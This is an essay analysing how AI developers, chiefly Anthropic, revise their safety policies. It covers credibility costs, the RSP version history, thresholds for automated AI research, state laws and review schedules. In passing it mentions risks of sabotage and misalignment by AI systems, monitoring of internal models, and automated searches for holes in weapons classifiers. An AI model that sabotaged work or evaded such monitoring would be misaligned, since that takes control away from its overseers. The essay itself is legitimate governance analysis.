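A policy-maker who can loosen a rule quickly can take the risk of tightening it quickly, but people may stop relying on a rule they expect to change. Investors don't have this problem when they reverse a trade, because brokers charge the same fee for buying and selling, whatever the reason. The amount of trust a rule-maker loses by changing a commitment depends on who makes the change, in which direction, for what reason and with how much notice.

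Reducing the trust a company loses when it changes a safety policy can do harm, because the fear of losing trust is much of what makes a company keep an expensive promise. This differs from reducing trading fees, which makes every investor better off.

### Why a loosening costs more than a tightening

People lose trust in a company partly because they learn about its motives from its decisions. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that a company revises its safety policy mainly to suit its business. They expect a company like that to loosen its rules in 90% of its revisions, and a company that only wants a better policy to loosen them in half. After one loosening, their 30% rises to

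$$\frac{0.3\times 0.9}{0.3\times 0.9+0.7\times 0.5}\approx 0.44.$$

After one tightening, it would fall to 8%. Two revisions that move a policy equally far can therefore have opposite effects on trust.

How much outsiders initially trust a revision depends on who makes it. Anthropic's chief executive proposes changes to a policy that restricts Anthropic's own products. Lawmakers who amend the AI Act don't sell the hiring software it regulates, although companies that do may lobby them. A revision can be right even if the reviser has a financial interest in it, but outsiders then have less reason to take the reviser's word that it is an improvement.

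Outsiders also judge a policy change by its reason and timing. They learn nothing about a company's motives when it corrects a misprint, because any company would do that. But a self-interested company is far more likely than a careful one to loosen a threshold just before a model crosses it. In August 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that he expected AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. He accepted that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they could never write strict ones, but he wanted a much higher bar for doing so when a particular event was approaching.

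### Why a promise should cost something to break

In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a government may abandon a plan even if it was the best one available and nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams to protect them. Once the houses are there, the government will prefer to build the dams. People foresee this and build the houses. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

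A promise to pause AI development has the same weakness. The company gains from the promise early, when researchers who care about safety join it and critics give it the benefit of the doubt. By the time it has to pause, it already has most of those gains, and pausing would mainly set it back.

Suppose that in nine cases out of ten the company would lose 10 by pausing, because the pause would delay a product. In the tenth it would lose 200, because a reckless competitor would take the lead. The promise to pause is worth 30 if outsiders are sure the company will keep it, and proportionally less if they expect the company to keep it only some of the time. The company breaks the promise whenever it would lose more by pausing than by losing outsiders' trust.

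| Trust lost by breaking the promise | What the company does | Value of the promise | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Never pauses, as everyone foresees | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | Pauses except in the extreme case | 27 | 14 | 13 |
| 250 | Always pauses | 30 | 29 | 1 |

Reducing the credibility penalty for breaking the promise from 250 to 50 makes the promise much more useful, because the company can break it in the one case where keeping it would be ruinous. But a penalty of only 5 makes the promise worthless.

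In 1992, the political economist Susanne Lohmann studied a similar choice for a government that appoints a central banker to keep inflation low. The banker dislikes inflation more than the government does, and the government can overrule the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. In normal times the penalty deters the government, so the banker follows the strict policy. After an extreme shock the government would accept the penalty, so the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. Lohmann found that the best penalty was above zero but not so high that the government would never accept it.

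This arrangement is also a band, since policy follows the rule after small shocks and departs from it after large ones. But the investor tolerates a band only because trading costs money, whereas Lohmann's government would choose to make overruling the banker difficult even if it could make it easy. A rule-maker who wants others to believe its promises may therefore want to keep them somewhat difficult to revise.

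In 2006, Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos asked how much freedom people should leave themselves when they expect both temptation and new information. Their main example is someone who wants to save but may later have a good reason to spend. Nobody else can check whether the reason is real, and a tempted person would claim to have one too. The economists proved that the best plan always includes a minimum level of saving. Under certain conditions, the person needs no other restriction.

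For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a minimum set of safeguards that it could not drop for any reason, with discretion over anything stricter. Anthropic's current policy is somewhat like this, because the company plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. But Anthropic's board can lower that minimum, so the company could still weaken its safeguards if it were tempted to.

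### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's promise to pause had exceptions from the start. As GovAI recounts, the first RSP let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and make a significant effort to persuade the American government to regulate.

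That exception resembled Lohmann's costly override, since Anthropic could depart from the rule only by making an embarrassing public admission. In February 2026 the company removed the promise instead of using the exception.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards fall short, with the exception for competitors | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
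| ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept |
| Security against state-backed attackers | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Two levels beyond current capabilities | Next level only |
| Written case that automated AI research is safe enough | Required from Anthropic | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Dangers covered | Included radiological and nuclear weapons, with cyberattacks under assessment | Removed these and added sabotage by AI systems |
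| Competitors' better safeguards | No general promise to match them | Significant effort to match them at similar cost |

The rewrite also introduced the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, and it required outside review in some circumstances. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger posed by other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

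Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The first applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second applies when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic must then match their protections. Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation that most worries Anthropic. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either promise applies.

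Anthropic gave three connected reasons for the rewrite. Its tests were too ambiguous to persuade others that its models were dangerous, American politics had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the requirements for the most capable models on its own. It cited a report from the research organization RAND that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards in a way that made them easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

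The RAND finding shows that the old promise would probably have forced a long pause. It doesn't show that pausing would have been wrong, since a promise to pause is meant for when a company can't make its models safe. Anthropic's case against pausing relies on its argument that a lone pause would let less careful developers set the pace. This is plausible if competitors are close behind, but less so if a pause would persuade governments to act. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

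### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy. The dispute is about what it had led people to expect.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that a binding promise does good only if its drafters foresaw the future well enough. If they didn't, the company may spend its effort on the wrong safeguards, or follow the letter of a rule its staff no longer think makes sense. He wanted people to judge each change on its merits, without presuming it was bad or fine. He also rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise its policy whenever it liked, since this change had taken a year from when he started pushing for it in February 2025.

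Outsiders find it hard to judge a change on its merits because they can't see most of the evidence. Forgiving every change the company could defend would also remove most of the promise's value, because Anthropic would then pause only when it already thought pausing was wise, which it could do without a promise. Karnofsky wanted some friction, though less than he had met, so he was arguing that changes should still damage credibility, but by less.

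Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that Anthropic should not pause merely because it had said it would. He also thought it more honest to drop the promise openly than to break it quietly later. But he held that people had relied on the promise, and that Anthropic had made future cooperation harder, both among AI companies and with governments. He also saw a pattern, because many people had earlier understood that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and then it did.

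The best evidence for the charge is what Anthropic's own employees said. Mowshowitz quotes an old exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the RSP made the conditions for pausing very clear. Hubinger cited its promise to stop scaling, or hold back new models, if the safety procedures fell behind. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company.

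Hubinger replied that he had meant the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Karnofsky said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Habryka's account of private conversations is also hard to check. But Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, who considers version 3.0 an improvement, conceded that the early text and many staff statements had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgment. GovAI also concluded that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. Thomas's concession and GovAI's conclusion are enough to show that people had reason to rely on the commitments.

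Habryka thought that Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy and that people should still hold it accountable for breaking a promise. These views are compatible. In the extreme case in the example above, breaking the promise is the better choice, but the company still loses 50 in trust. If outsiders waived that penalty whenever the company had a good excuse, it would have a strong reason to describe ordinary cases as extreme.

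GovAI's researchers first reacted negatively to the rewrite, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it closely. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they valued the new reports, especially their coverage of models used only inside the company. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and assesses its own progress, and suggested it could have promised a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

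They also compared the rewrite with keeping the old promise and later invoking the exception. They argued that this alternative would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its models added little danger even when they added a lot. The objection is sound, but version 3.0 leaves much of the temptation in place because Anthropic can still justify going ahead by comparing its models with competitors' models, as long as the board and the Trust approve.

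Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. The pause in general releases that began on November 30 could become such a case, but it was only five days old on December 5. If it lasts, it will support Karnofsky's view that a company can pause without having promised to.

### Five versions of the AI research threshold

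Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other.

| Version | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | AI systems that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | Two separate levels: automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, and dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute |
| 3.0 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
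| 3.1 | A reworded test, with some substantive changes to match Anthropic's intent |
| 3.4 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of progress that plausibly comes from AI and seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration |

Version 3.0 loosened the policy by removing the lower of the two levels. Previously, if a model could do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks. Under version 3.0, such a model no longer triggered any requirement.

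Version 3.4 is harder to classify. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. This version therefore excludes cases where AI research tools only offset a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays constant, which makes the threshold harder to meet. It also defines a doubling of the rate of progress more exactly, as achieving in one year what would take two at the baseline rate. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold to count as a doubling.

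The timing could make an outsider suspicious. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and the next Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models as of July 15. METR's figure for the acceleration was 1.97, and a baseline only 1.5% lower would have raised it to two.

The measurements are much less precise than that. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR later estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. With a range that wide, small differences in wording can decide whether the threshold counts as met. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's public findings alongside the RSP and concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part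 in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

Anthropic moved toward the same conclusion in successive versions of its share prospectus, which Zinner compared. In the first, filed on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the amended version, filed in early November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The determination of November 10 followed about a week later and relied on expectations about future models.

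The November determination is evidence against the most suspicious reading of version 3.4, that the company reworded the threshold to avoid meeting it. A company doing that would be unlikely to announce four months later that it had met the threshold. The determination also fits Karnofsky's argument that people assess risk more honestly when an unwelcome answer has milder consequences for them. The old policy could have forced a pause, while the current one mostly calls for work such as ambitious security research and keeping central records of all critical AI development.

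But investors can sue a company for leaving important facts out of a prospectus, so the risk of a lawsuit could have prompted the disclosure regardless of what the RSP required. Outsiders also can't check the determination, because Anthropic has not named the future models it has in mind or said how much acceleration it expects from them.

It is also unclear what the determination obliges Anthropic to do. Anthropic must get an outside review when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model. The day before the determination, Anthropic said it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The company could therefore have met its threshold without having a model that requires a review. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead covers models that it will "imminently develop", but applies only if there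 is clear evidence that no competitor is close. That evidence would be hard to find, because OpenAI's latest model is roughly level with Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index.

### How to tell better wording from a moved line

The most direct way to tell whether a revision clarifies a threshold or moves it is to apply the old and new wording to the same evidence. If both give the same answer for every model so far, the revision was probably a clarification. If they give different answers for any model, the company has moved the threshold, whatever its reasons.

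Outsiders can rarely run this test on the AI research threshold, because the evidence is confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders could instead check whether the changes mostly go in one direction. If honest corrections loosen a policy as often as they tighten it, four in a row would all loosen it by chance one time in sixteen. But a company may need years to make that many comparable changes.

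Redlines, the marked-up comparisons that Anthropic publishes, let readers find every altered word. They are most useful for small changes that a summary might understate, such as the footnote in version 2.2, and much less useful for a complete rewrite. They also don't explain why a passage was removed. For example, GovAI found no explanation in version 3.0 for the removal of nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) helps with later changes because its introduction has separate sections on the two revised thresholds.

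Board approval slows hasty changes, and the directors can see confidential evidence. But they are responsible for the company's business as well as its safety, so outsiders learn only a little from their approval. Since version 3.2 of the policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of Risk Reports. Mowshowitz observed that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

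Employees are another check, since they can object if a public report leaves out something important. Before version 3.4, Anthropic shared unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share across a growing company. That concern is reasonable, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice a misleading omission.

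Outside review can do more, provided the reviewer is free to disagree. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* for February 2026 concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. The terms of these reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. For its November assessments, METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

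In the earlier example, suppose a good reviewer would endorse 90% of the loosenings that a sincere company proposes, but only 30% of those from a company that mainly wants to suit its business. Without a review, one loosening raised the outsiders' suspicion from 30% to 44%. If the reviewer endorses the change, their suspicion falls to 20%, and if the reviewer rejects it, their suspicion rises to 84%. Review therefore makes good revisions easier for a company to make and bad ones harder, whereas a faster approval process makes both easier.

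Outside reviewers currently assess Anthropic's Risk Reports, but nobody outside the company has to assess changes to the RSP itself. Anthropic could ask a reviewer to apply the old and new thresholds to the unredacted evidence and publish only whether the results differ. This would reveal very little to competitors and give the public a comparison it can't make itself.

### Promises that nobody believes

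Leaving an unrealistic promise in a policy can also destroy trust. Karnofsky thought that no leading AI company would pause for long because of a voluntary policy. If he was right, Anthropic would have abandoned its promise as soon as it became expensive, and people might then have dismissed all such policies as empty. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had never believed the promise. He could recall only one partial exception to a pattern of AI companies backing out of expensive safety promises when the time came to keep them.

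Suppose a company would lose 10 units of trust by withdrawing a promise to pause now, and 40 by breaking it when a pause is required. If the company is certain it would break the promise, it should withdraw it now if the chance that a pause will be required is above 25%. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. Less than nine months later, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold. It had reworded the threshold in the meantime, so it might not have met the old version at the same time, but the old promise could well have required a pause soon.

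Withdrawing a promise early also has a downside, because a promise can change a company's behavior even if the company would eventually break it. Anthropic says the RSP made it build stronger safeguards to meet the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky agreed that the policy had given many teams a shared goal, but thought the higher standards were too far out of reach to have the same effect. A company in this position could replace the requirement it can't meet with the strictest one it expects to meet, and keep the rest of the policy.

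Once a company has lost trust, it also has less to lose by revising again. Suppose lost credibility makes up fifteen sixteenths of the cost of a revision in the band model, and that part then disappears. The best band becomes half as wide, and the company revises every three months instead of once a year. Corrections become easier to make, but outsiders have less reason to plan around any particular version. Anthropic published four more versions soon after version 3.0, but faults in the new text are enough to explain most of the changes, and some of the changes strengthened outside oversight.

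### Whether other developers followed

GovAI feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, since many had modeled theirs on the RSP. No clear case of this has come to light. The best-documented cases of other large developers loosening their policies came before Anthropic's change, at OpenAI in April 2025, xAI in August 2025 and Google DeepMind in September 2025.

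Some of those changes resembled Anthropic's. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both begun to consider competitors' models when deciding what to release, and Anthropic had added its exception for competitors even earlier, in version 2.0. The idea that a company's duties depend on what its rivals do was therefore spreading well before February 2026.

The lack of a clear case is weak evidence that Anthropic's rewrite did no harm, because the other large developers have published few new versions of their policies since. A company could also be influenced by Anthropic's example without citing it. OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, under way since August 2026, will be a better test. Constantin linked that rewrite to Astra's approach to the Critical threshold, not to Anthropic's example. But if OpenAI loosens its requirements at that threshold, it will be changing a rule that one of its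 own models has already triggered.

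## Rules that respond without being rewritten

A contingent rule sets out in advance what a company will do under a stated condition. For example, a policy can list the safeguards required at each level of AI ability. The safeguards in use can then change overnight, even if the text stays the same for years, and the company still keeps its word because it is doing what it always told people it would do.

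The band model can be used to estimate roughly how much such a rule could save. Under the rule, only changes that the drafters failed to anticipate open a policy gap. If they anticipated three quarters of the variance in the best policy, the remaining volatility is half what it was. In the earlier example, the policy-maker would then revise every two years instead of every year, and the yearly cost would fall from 0.33 to 0.17. This saves the cost of one revision each year, so the rule is worth having if writing and running it costs less than that.

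But someone must be able to tell when the condition holds. If the rule follows a measurement with a typical error of $e$, the policy will still be off by about $e$ after it responds, which adds $ke^2$ to the yearly cost. In the example, an error of 0.41 cancels the saving.

### When the condition is unclear or the danger is new

Some ambiguity is a drafting fault. Version 3.0 of the RSP described AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean either doubling the pace of overall progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which doesn't necessarily double progress. Version 3.1 resolved the ambiguity with a clearer sentence.

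Wording a rule more clearly doesn't help when the evidence is ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations. When that happens, the outcome depends on the company's judgment rather than on the rule.

The response that a rule triggers can also be vague. Zinner reported that after Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, the company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications." The RSP sets no deadlines for the work it calls for once that threshold is met.

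Anthropic had earlier found a good way around an unclear condition. Its policy required a written case about the risks if a model could do the work of a junior researcher, and by the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 the company was struggling to rule that out. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6, although it had determined that the model was below the threshold. It is far easier to judge whether one model is clearly better than another than whether a model can replace an employee. The looser condition works because a report takes relatively little effort. If it triggered a pause in development instead, each false alarm would do the company serious harm.

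No preset condition covers a danger that nobody foresaw. The RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in important roles, and automated research, but not breaking codes. Anthropic could still respond to that danger because its staff were free to act outside the RSP. Its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* describes changes to its rules for customers and expanded safeguards against finding new ways to break widely used cryptography. But rules for customers don't settle what Anthropic itself should do with a model that can break codes.

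### How a fixed number goes stale

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A presidential order in October 2023 used the same threshold. Developers can calculate how many operations a model will take before they start training it, but they can't test its abilities until it is finished.

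By December 2026, a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations no longer identified the most capable models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer operations than that, and often far fewer (reported in 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes the same figure in Kaplan's article on pretraining loss, along with McCandlish's clarification that it includes reinforcement learning. The figure can therefore be fairly compared with California's definition.

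The consequences are limited for now. A company with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework once it has begun to train a single model above the threshold. A commenter on backslashN's post thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, might well exceed it. But the law requires a transparency report only for new releases above the threshold, so Anthropic could release a record-setting model below it without publishing one. Anthropic publishes similar documents anyway. A company that kept all its models just below the threshold would have no duties under the law, however capable the models were.

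The number became outdated because training methods improve. In an RSP example, Anthropic supposes that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could use about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a thirtieth as many, to match a model that needed $10^{26}$ in October 2023. Regulators might not notice, since McCandlish also said people usually overestimate how much computing Anthropic uses.

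### Keeping a threshold current

An indexed threshold adjusts by formula. If efficiency improves by a factor of $a$ each year, a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of ability should fall to

$$C(t) = \frac{10^{26}}{a^t}$$

after $t$ years. Drafters who assumed a factor of 3 when the truth was 4 would have a threshold 2.4 times too high after three years. They would also have to decide what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to catch a fixed danger should fall as methods improve, and will eventually reach small companies and universities. One meant to cover only the largest training runs should rise as developers buy more chips.

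| Kind of threshold | Example | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | SB 53's $10^{26}$ operations | Developers know in advance whether it applies | Goes stale |
| Indexed number | A number that falls threefold each year | Adjusts without a new decision | Depends on efficiency figures that companies keep secret |
| Capability test | The RSP's thresholds | Closest to the danger itself | Slow, often ambiguous, and possible only once a model exists |
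| Power to amend | Article 51 of the EU AI Act | Can respond to changes that no formula anticipated | Somebody has to use it |

California gives nobody the power to change the number in its definition quickly. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition so that it covers models at the frontier. Any change then requires the legislature to act. Given what Anthropic has disclosed, the department could hardly recommend keeping the current number in its first recommendation.

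Article 51 of the AI Act combines several of these methods. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities," which the Act defines as matching or exceeding the most advanced models, so the bar rises as models improve. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has such capabilities, but the developer can argue otherwise. The European Commission can also apply these rules to a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It must change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, but the European Parliament and the member states have at least three months to object.

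It is better to let officials apply a rule to models below its computing threshold, because an outdated threshold then does less harm. But officials still have to notice those models first, and developers below the threshold have no automatic duty to report how much computing they used.

### A slow core with faster annexes

Rule-makers can also split a policy into separate documents and make some easier to change than others. At Anthropic, for example, the board has to approve any change to the RSP, while the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months.

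Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must keep to that description or track and report noteworthy changes. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. A new safeguard can become the standard for later conduct this way, without a board vote.

Changes can still go unreported for months. Since version 3.4, a report can describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. If reports come six months apart, a change made just after one report's cutoff may stay out of the public record for about seven months. Off-cycle analyses are meant to cover the most important changes sooner. But the 30-day limit for models used only inside the company starts when Anthropic decides that a model is significantly riskier, and the RSP sets no deadline for that decision.

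The Roadmap is even easier to change. Anthropic promises to try not to lower a goal just because it can't meet that goal, and it keeps the old wording of its goals in a public archive. One goal was to build a method for finding holes in its weapons classifiers that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic compared its automated system with paid searches that ran from April to September 2026, and declared the goal complete on October 6.

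That was five weeks before Anthropic determined that it had met the AI research threshold, for which the RSP lists a broader version of the same measure. The Roadmap had given it a head start. But Anthropic set the goal, built the system and judged the result, the weakness GovAI had pointed out.

Layering can also make a policy look more stable than it is. A company could keep its core text unchanged for years by moving everything important into documents that two executives can rewrite. The core should therefore state what outsiders most need to rely on: the minimum safeguards, who can change the annexes, and the limits on those changes. Test procedures and technical specifications can go in the annexes. Anthropic also handles legal requirements that go beyond the RSP in separate documents, so a new law needn't require a new version of the policy.

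### The pause of November 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced several delays on November 30, and some reports treated them as one. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently paused" the general release of new frontier models, so the pause may have begun before the announcement (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

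Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

On the public evidence, the RSP did not require the pause in releases. Anthropic has not announced that either of its two promises to delay applied. The RSP also requires weapons classifiers at least as robust as the company's first ones, but Amodei was describing a higher standard for more capable models. The RSP might have required the pause if an unreleased model had reached the threshold for novel weapons, because Anthropic would then have had to extend its protections to more uses. The company has not said that this happened.

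The RSP leaves Anthropic free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it, so the company could respond quickly without rewriting the policy. But the pause was discretionary. Outsiders could not have predicted it from the policy, and no published test determines when it should end. Amodei said only that the company might extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

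A pause may be less expensive than companies fear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's price is weak evidence, particularly for a company listed for less than two weeks, but it doesn't suggest that investors punished the delay.

Amodei announced a contingent rule at the same time. After training each model that "advances the frontier," Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. The 14-day wait is a trial, and Amodei wants a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Outsiders with access to the company could easily check the dates, though someone would have to define which models advance the frontier.

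*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlines legislation to slow AI development. Johnson reports that Amodei would rather block training and release until safeguards are ready than limit computing power, because blocking them would give developers a reason to build safer technology. Contingent rules generally have this advantage, since a developer can shorten its wait by meeting the condition, provided it knows what the condition is.

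### What the law requires of a review

Governments have begun to require companies to review their frameworks. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union relies on a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act.

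| Rule | Interval | Triggers for a review | Explanation of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | At least once a year | Each company describes its own | New text and a justification within 30 days of a material change |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Once a year | None between reviews, but each must consider changes in models' abilities and industry practice | Publication of material changes |
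| EU code of practice | At least every 12 months | Good reason to think the framework is, or will become, materially inadequate, or that the company isn't following it | A record of how and why the text changed, with full access for the EU's AI Office within five business days |

The European code comes closest to a band. A company must assess its framework without waiting for its annual assessment if it notices a good reason to, such as a serious incident, a near miss, a safeguard that has become less effective or a model that has gained new abilities. It must also normally update its report on its most capable models at least every six months.

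A year is a long time between reviews, since every measure of recent progress considered earlier pointed to an interval of less than eight months. California's requirement that companies describe their own triggers could make up for this, but a company can satisfy it with a vague description.

These rules also do little to slow a company that wants to loosen its policy. SB 53 lets a company publish its justification up to a month after the change, and by then it may have released a model under the new policy. Nobody outside the company has to approve the change or agree with the reasons. The duty to explain is still useful against unexplained changes like those at xAI and Google DeepMind.

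### What other fields have tried

American medical device makers normally need the FDA's permission to make significant changes to their software. Under a predetermined change control plan, a maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without asking again. Other significant changes still need a new application.

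AI developers could use such plans for their tests. Anthropic's first RSP required the board to approve particular tests in advance. Anthropic dropped this requirement in version 2.0 because its best tests changed too often. The board could instead have approved a procedure for replacing tests, such as running the old and new ones on the same models and showing that the new one is at least as likely to detect the same ability. This procedure would also have covered the autonomy tasks that staff replaced in 2024 without a formal amendment.

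These plans have a short record. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve them in December 2022, and the agency completed its guidance for AI devices two years later. The plans show that a regulator can approve changes before anyone makes them. It is too early to know whether patients are as safe as they would be if the FDA approved each change separately.

A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. This forces them to reconsider the rule, but they often renew it with little change. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 put expiry dates on sixteen surveillance powers, and Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. In the 1970s, many American states passed laws that would abolish agencies legislators didn't vote to renew, but about a dozen states later repealed or suspended these laws, partly because reviewing the agencies took so much work.

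Expiry dates are a poor default for basic safeguards, because a deadlock over renewal would end the protection. They suit emergency measures better. Tightening rules because of one alarming test is reasonable if the developer can loosen them again quickly, and an expiry date provides a way to do that.

**Planned adaptation.** In 2010, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed American health, safety and environmental regulation for programs that both commit officials to revisit a rule and produce the research needed to do so. They found few, and one of the best examples was air pollution regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency must review its limits on common pollutants every five years. When it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997, industry disputed the studies behind them. The Health Effects Institute, which the agency and car makers fund jointly, reanalyzed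 the data and largely confirmed the findings. The agency tightened the limits in 2006, 2012 and 2024.

The agency often missed its five-year deadlines, and AI policies need to be reviewed more often than that. But developers could still tie research to review as the agency did, by commissioning a laboratory trial well before the review that needs its results. They would have to accept that the models tested will no longer be the newest by the time of the review.

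**Monitoring bands.** A government that promises to keep its currency within fixed limits gives traders a limit to bet against. On September 16, 1992, Britain spent billions defending the lower limit for the pound and gave up that evening. The economist John Williamson later proposed monitoring bands, in which the central bank normally leaves the currency alone inside the band and may intervene outside it, but doesn't promise to keep the currency within the band. Hardly any country formally adopted one, so there is little evidence of how well they work.

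The checkpoint for autonomous replication in version 2.0 of the RSP was a soft threshold of this kind. People are more willing to admit that a model has reached a soft threshold, but the company can also more easily do nothing when one does.

### A schedule that combines them

A large developer could combine these devices as follows. The exact numbers are judgment calls, but each part addresses a problem found in the theory or the record.

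| Part | What the developer does | Reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Tracks a few published measures and every serious incident | Catches jumps between reviews | The measures may miss the ability that matters |
| Fixed reviews | Reviews the policy's text every three months and publishes the result, even if nothing changes | Limits how long a gap can go unnoticed | Reviews can become a formality |
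| Emergency tightening | Lets either of two senior officers impose stricter safeguards at once, for up to 90 days | Waiting can allow permanent harm | The officers may hesitate when a release is at stake |
| Loosening | Waits for a scheduled review, an outside opinion and 60 days' notice | Protects trust and resists commercial pressure | A badly chosen safeguard lasts longer |
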